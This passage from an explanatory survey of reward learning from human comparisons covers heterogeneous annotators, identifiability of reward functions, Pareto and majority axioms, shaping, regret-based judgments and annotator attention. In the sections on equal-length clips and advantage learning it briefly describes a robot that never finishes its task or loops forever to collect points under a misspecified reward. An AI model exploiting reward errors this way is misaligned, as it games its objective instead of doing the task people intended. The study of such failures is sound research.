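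A large spread may mean that people disagree, or that each of them is unsure. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, no estimator that minimises a total loss over the data can reliably recover how much the utility difference between two answers varies from person to person. Anchors fix the scale of the spread, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

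*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single language model for everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user. Even minimal information about the annotators helps, and the paper shows that feedback from every type of user on each comparison is enough to learn the best such model.

### Can we discover the types of annotator?

Suppose nobody recorded who the annotators were. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that it is impossible in general to infer what types of people they are from one pairwise choice per person, even with infinitely many people. It can be possible if each person picks the best of three options instead.

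Suppose half of all annotators like long answers and half like short ones. For the first half, utility rises by 2 from a short answer to a medium one, and by another 2 from medium to long. For the second half it falls by the same amounts. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, the two halves cancel out, and any pair of answers splits evenly. The same would happen if everyone were indifferent to length. Choices from all three answers tell the two cases apart:

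| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like long answers, half like short ones | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone is indifferent to length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people in the divided group like medium answers best, and pairwise choices never show this.

The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, has several conditions. Each person's utility must be a weighted sum of known features, and her choices must follow the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three or more options. The features must vary freely around zero, and which answers a person sees must not depend on her type. Extreme weights must be rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry condition matters in the example above because, with a different kind of noise, people might avoid the medium answer for some other reason.

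Pairwise choices can also reveal a person's weights if she makes enough of them, but the number of different comparisons she needs grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed a training method that infers annotators' types. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each type, and estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type based on how well that type's copy predicts her choices. It then retrains each copy, giving more weight to the annotators who are more likely to belong to its type, and repeats both steps.

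The experiment used simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. For the two opposites, the best copy predicted 58% of choices correctly after training on choices from three options, but only 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third personality, training on pairs did slightly better, at 65% versus 63%. Models given the true types and plenty of data reached 76% and 77% for the opposites, so the types can be hard to learn in practice even when they are identifiable in theory.

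After finding the types, the developer still has to decide how to treat them. Chidambaram and colleagues train a single model to minimize the loss of the worst-off type. In a simulation based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, this reduced the largest loss from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73.

### Do richer representations help?

A reward model turns the text of an answer into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and computes a score from it, so answers with the same representation get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask whether a representation that distinguishes more answers makes the model better.

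For each pair of answers, let p be the pooled probability that people pick the first, and q the probability that the scores imply. Let m be the average of p over all the pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one. Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss = average KL(p, m) + average KL(m, q),

where the excess loss is how much worse the model predicts choices than someone who knows every p, and KL is the KL divergence. The first part, the *embedding loss*, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, the *agreement cost*, arises when the scores can't match the probabilities that remain.

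We can see both parts in the cycle at the start of this section. If the representation can't distinguish A from C, B beats one of them a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time, so m is one half. Equal scores match this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is about 0.08 bits per comparison. If the representation distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero. But the model now has to fit the whole cycle, and its best scores are still equal, so the agreement cost is about 0.08 bits per comparison.

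Dong and colleagues prove that as a representation gets richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They measured the loss and the cost on three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They represented the items with pretrained language encoders and varied how many numbers each representation contained. With more numbers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

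The rise in agreement cost is a warning that better features won't remove every error, but it doesn't explain why the total loss should rise. If a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one, and the model is free to choose any scores, it can copy the simpler model's scores, so its best possible loss can't be higher. In the example, the loss only moved from one part to the other. A minimum at an intermediate size must come from something else, such as incomplete training or limits on the scores. Developers therefore have no reason to discard information about answers just to hide cycles.

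### Should the model respect unanimous preferences?

Another way to judge a pooled ranking is to check whether it has certain basic properties. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one of two answers, the model ranks that answer above the other. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists.

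The Borda count satisfies the first property but not the second. In the grant example, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, yet B gets the highest score. Whether this is a fault depends on whether we want to follow the majority or maximize average utility. If the students who need the grant care ten times as much as the others, ranking B first gives higher average utility than ranking A first.

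Ge and colleagues show that a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features can violate even Pareto optimality. This can happen with Bradley–Terry training and a wide range of similar methods, even when each annotator's own ranking comes from such a weighted sum.

A simplified example from Hollender and Kraiczy helps explain why. Suppose everyone values a unit of accuracy ten times as much as a unit of detail. Answer A has one unit more detail than answer B. Answer C is 0.01 units more accurate than B and 0.01 units less detailed. Everyone therefore ranks them A, C, B. Now suppose the model's weights are limited in size. A differs from the other two almost entirely in detail, and it appears in two of the three comparisons, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail. The model then ranks B above C, although everyone prefers C.

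Even if real training has no explicit limit, disagreement between annotators keeps the gaps between scores, and so the weights, from growing too large.

In these examples, the model reverses a unanimous preference only between answers that are almost identical. The examples prove that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common or serious.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues that reward-based training satisfies pairwise majority consistency if only one person labels each pair. This offers limited reassurance, because the "majority" for each pair is then a single person. If 55% of people prefer A to B, a single label will favour B 45% of the time.

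Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. However, their counterexamples for polynomials use more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A model flexible enough to give every answer in a set its own score would avoid the problem for that set.

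They then change the data instead. If the differences between compared answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction, weighted-sum models satisfy Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions. In the example, this would stop comparisons about detail from outweighing those about accuracy. Dong and colleagues credit the paper with restoring both properties, but the paper's November 2026 version shows that pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are unlikely to be spread this evenly, so developers would have to select or reweight them.

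Pareto optimality has little practical effect with thousands of annotators, because they will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply it to principles instead of people, counting comparisons on helpfulness and on harmlessness as separate votes on each pair of answers. A violation then means that the reward model gives the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

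Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both properties for weighted-sum models, but it combines rankings instead of minimising a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into current training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that violates both properties less often than the Bradley–Terry model does, though it guarantees neither. The algorithm also works when people have compared only some of the pairs or when their pooled preferences form cycles.

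## Which reward functions can comparison data not tell apart?

Even with unlimited answers from one person, more than one reward function can fit the data. Some of these functions differ in ways that don't matter, because training on them would produce the same system. Other differences would lead to opposite behaviour.

### A different constant for every prompt

Comparisons can't determine the zero point of a set of scores, and if people only compare answers to the same prompt, every prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. Suppose a reward model scores two answers about Nadia's wine stain at 2 and 1. If we add 100 to both and leave the scores for all other prompts alone, no predicted probability changes.

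This normally has no effect on training. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, training looks for the language model that maximises the average score of its answers, minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting model. If we add a constant to every score for a prompt, the average rises by the same amount whatever the model answers, so the best model is still the best. That model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

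(starting probability) × exp(score/τ).

If the two answers about the stain were equally likely at first and τ is 1, the model ends up giving the better one 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

The constants do matter if someone uses the scores to compare answers to different prompts. For example, a developer might discard training answers that score below 3, or have the system decline to answer if its best attempt scores too low. To determine the constants, we could ask people to compare answers to different prompts, or to judge each answer against a common standard such as "acceptable".

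The constants also matter if the system's answers influence which prompts come next. Suppose a chatbot can settle a question in one reply that scores 2, or spread the advice over three replies that score 1 each. The longer conversation has the higher total, 3 to 2. Subtracting 1 from every score gives the shorter one the higher total, 1 to 0, but doesn't change any comparison between replies to the same message.

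### Tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, a reward function gives a number to each step. The system learns to maximise the total, usually with later steps counting slightly less, and people compare recordings of its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions produce exactly the same comparisons.

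Suppose a robot has to apply a cleaner to a carpet and then rinse it out. One reward function gives it 1 point for rinsing and nothing for anything else. Another gives 0.4 points for applying the cleaner, 0.6 for rinsing and -0.4 for stopping without rinsing. If all steps count equally, a finished job earns 1 point under both functions and an abandoned one earns 0. Comparisons of whole attempts therefore can't tell the functions apart.

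The second function is a *shaped* version of the first. To shape a reward function, we choose a number Φ(s) for every state s, with 0 for states in which the task is over. We then replace the reward R for a step from s to s' with

R + γΦ(s') - Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. In the example, Φ is 0.4 when there is cleaner on the carpet and 0 otherwise. Over a whole attempt, these additions cancel out except for Φ of the starting state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which behaviour is best. The constant for each prompt is a special case, in which the task has one step and the prompt is the starting state.

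Shorter clips can reveal shaping. If people compare a clip of the robot applying the cleaner with one of it standing still, the first reward function predicts an even split, while the second, if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that 60% prefer the clip with the cleaner.

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data.

| What people compare | How they choose | What stays unknown | Is the best behaviour known? |
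|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | Bradley–Terry | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole attempts | Bradley–Terry | Shaping that shifts all totals equally, rewards for steps the robot can't reach | Yes |
| Gambles over whole attempts | Always the higher expected total | The same, and the unit | Yes |
| Clips of any length | Always the higher total | The unit, and in some tasks everything except the order and signs of the rewards | Not always |

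The last row shows again that a person who never makes mistakes reveals less. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to gain some amount or lose 10. Someone who always picks the better outcome ranks the gain first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the gain is 9 or 11. The risk is worth taking only if the gain is more than 10, so this person's choices don't show whether to take it.

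The "yes" answers apply only to the environment in which people made the comparisons. For example, if the robot trained in a house without a cat, comparisons of its attempts don't determine the reward for spraying a cat with cleaner. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a new environment contains very different situations, the learned rewards there depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises. Comparisons from several environments would help.

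People could also compare descriptions of situations that never occurred. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes learning reward functions from such comparisons for tasks such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. The results were at least as good as those from real recordings, but a known reward function or a language model made the comparisons, not people.

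Further ambiguities arise when people judge by several objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people call two attempts incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Their model learns a separate reward for each objective. It predicts people's answers from the sum and spread of the differences in utility between the two attempts on each objective, so swapping the rewards for speed and safety would change no prediction. We could tell the two rewards apart by asking people to compare a few attempts on speed alone.

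### A constant for every step

A more serious ambiguity arises when people compare clips of equal length, as they often do in research. Suppose the true reward is -1 for every step until the robot finishes, so its best plan is to finish quickly. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, every ten-step clip gains 20 points, and no comparison between them changes. But the robot now earns 1 point per step, so its best plan is never to finish.

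Knox and colleagues found that reward learning failed catastrophically in simple tasks of this kind unless they dealt with the problem. One solution is to treat a finished task as continuing with steps worth 0, and to include some of those steps in the clips. A constant of 2 points per step then adds only 8 points to a clip with four working steps and six steps after the end, but 20 points to a clip with ten working steps, so comparing the two helps determine the constant. Comparing clips of different lengths also works. The constant is harmless if every attempt takes the same number of steps.

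### Judging decisions instead of results

All these results assume that people compare clips by their total reward. Suppose two clips show a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before any damage, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second because the driver makes better decisions.

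They therefore propose that people compare clips by *regret*. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) - (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V(s) is the highest total reward the driver could still earn from state s. Regret is zero if every decision in the clip was the best one available. Suppose each step costs 1 point until the robot reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of -2, so a Bradley–Terry model based on total reward predicts an even split. But the regrets are 0 and 4, and a model based on regret predicts that people prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

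Knox and colleagues prove that if people pick the clip with less regret more than half the time, unlimited comparisons of equally long clips are enough to determine the best behaviour. A constant added to every step's reward is no longer undetectable, because it can change which decisions are best. In their delivery-task experiment, regret also predicted people's choices better than total reward did. But people can judge by regret only if they recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they know little about.

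Most reward-learning methods still assume that people compare behaviour by its total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what these methods learn if people instead judge how good the decisions are. The fitted "reward" for an action then measures how far that action falls short of the best one. The best action in every state scores 0 and any worse action scores less, so a robot that maximises the total still acts optimally.

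This is true only if the scores are exact. If estimation errors make the total for some loop of actions slightly positive, the robot can collect points forever by repeating that loop. If the totals for all loops are negative, it will always end the task, even when it should carry on. Taking the highest-scoring action each time, instead of adding up the scores, avoids the problem. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better.

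Chatbot developers do something similar when they train the system to score highly on each reply separately. If annotators judge only a reply's immediate value, this training ignores the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. But if they judge whether the reply was the best thing to say at that point, they have already taken that effect into account, and the same training is appropriate.

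We could test whether people judge decisions or outcomes by showing them the same decision with a lucky and an unlucky outcome. Someone who judges decisions should consider the two cases equally good. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, so clear instructions may be enough to get them to use the standard we want.

### What people want and how they choose

People also make systematic mistakes. The observer then has two unknowns: what a person wants, and how she turns what she wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown a *planner*. It is a rule that takes any reward function and returns behaviour. They prove that

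for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.

We can prove the theorem in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour. It applies even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations can't help.

Suppose Nadia always picks the longer of two answers. These explanations all fit her choices perfectly:

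| What Nadia wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks what she wants |
| Thorough answers | She mistakes length for thoroughness |
| Nothing | She picks the longer answer out of habit |
| To make exactly the choices she makes | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
| To avoid making those choices | She always does what she wants least |

The last three are *degenerate* explanations, which we can construct for any behaviour. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate explanations are among the simplest, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

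Any explanation lets us calculate the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a little extra code, so the behaviour can't be much more complex than the explanation. A degenerate explanation takes only a little more code than the behaviour itself, so no explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that sensible explanations are more complex. Such explanations have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

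We can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation is about as simple as before. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, we can change the sign of every score and assume that people usually pick the *lower*-scored option. The predictions are identical, but a system trained on the new scores would give the answers people reject. Developers rule this out by assuming that people usually pick the better answer.

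### Replies to the theorem

One response is to build known biases into the model. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred people's preferences at the same time. Suppose Tom plans every evening to go for a run the next morning, but always stays in bed. If our model allows only random mistakes, we will probably infer that he doesn't want to run. A model with a bias towards immediate comfort can explain both the plans and the lie-ins. But this approach can't correct for biases that the researchers left out.

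Another response is to learn the biases from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do in 2019. One of their approaches trains a model of the planner on tasks where the reward is known. A second starts with a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. The first approach has to assume that people have the same biases in new tasks, and the second has to assume that people are not too far from rational.

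Armstrong and Mindermann recommend making such assumptions explicit, and call them *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as choosing well. For example, we might assume that Nadia chooses well when the answers are short and she has plenty of time, and that any different choices she makes under time pressure are mistakes. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests that they already share many such assumptions.

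Knowing how a person reached her decision may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that he probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks from his confident manner that he has a stronger one. If we knew whether she relied on the cards or on his manner, we could tell which goal she had. But we would have to interpret what goes on in her head correctly.

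None of these replies refutes the theorem, because each adds an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify. But the assumptions can be modest. For example, we don't need to know all of Nadia's biases to reject the idea that she always does what she wants least.

### Three causes of one choice frequency

Xing describes a similar problem for comparisons of AI answers with the model

log odds = default + attention × true difference.

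The *true difference* is how much better one answer is by the standard the annotator should apply, once she has considered everything relevant. *Attention* measures how strongly this difference affects her choice, and can vary from pair to pair. The *default* covers influences unrelated to this difference, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The model is motivated by an economic theory in which examining options takes effort, but doesn't strictly follow from it.

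Suppose annotators pick A over B 55% of the time, so the log odds are 0.2. Many combinations explain this:

| Default | Attention | True difference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | The answers are close |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | A is much better, but the reason is hard to notice |
| 0.2 | 0 | anything | The choices say nothing about quality |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | -2 | B is much better, but A has a more appealing format |

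Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate true differences between answers, attention levels and defaults. Whatever true differences and attention levels we assume, we can choose defaults that fit the data exactly. If we rule out defaults, the majority shows which answer is better but not by how much, because a different level of attention for each pair can explain any size of difference.

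When raters split almost evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or the raters may have overlooked a difference between them. The Bradley–Terry model gives the answers similar scores in both cases.

This ambiguity can also lead us to collect more answers that give no information about quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer about a pair gives the most information about the score difference when the split is even, which is a reason to ask more questions about such pairs. But if attention is zero, the answers to those questions are random, whatever the quality of the options.

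### How many answers does low attention cost?

Suppose there is no default, we know the level of attention, and we only want to find out which of two answers is better. If α is the largest probability of error we accept, Xing proves that the number of answers must be at least

4(1 - 2α)²/(attention² × difference²).

With α = 0.05 and a difference of 0.5, this gives about 13 answers if attention is 1, and about 1,300 if attention is 0.1. These are lower limits. A majority vote would need about 43 and 4,300 answers, respectively.

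Because the formula contains the square of attention, doubling attention helps as much as collecting four times as many answers. If annotators were twice as attentive when given three times as long per answer, it would be better to give them that time and collect a third as many answers.

Even the larger numbers are enough only if there is no default. With attention of 0.1 and a difference of 0.5 in A's favour, a default of 0.1 in B's favour makes B win more than half the time, so more answers would only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion.

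### Separating default, attention and difference

If the default comes from the order of the answers, we can measure it by swapping them. Suppose annotators pick A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log odds are 0.85 and 0, so the order adds or subtracts about 0.42. Without this effect, annotators would pick A about 60% of the time. To measure the effect of format, we would have to rewrite both answers in the same format, which may be hard without changing their quality.

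We can measure attention with pairs whose true difference is known. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in each of the 31,854 comparisons. The effect of a one-step difference on the log odds ranged from 0.45 for one person to 2.70 for another. Without a default, these two people would pick the closer bar 61% and 94% of the time when the bars differed by one step.

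We could copy a chatbot's answer, add a factual error to the copy and see how often annotators prefer the original. But we would learn only about similar errors, and annotators may notice planted errors more easily than natural ones.

Xing also recommends recording response times, but these may not reveal hidden differences. An annotator who overlooks a serious error might hesitate just as long as one comparing answers that really are close.

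A more direct test is to ask about the same pair again after an expert has checked both answers and pointed out any errors. If the share preferring one answer rises from 55% to 90%, the annotators had probably missed something important. If it stays near 55%, the answers may be close, or the expert may have missed the same problem.
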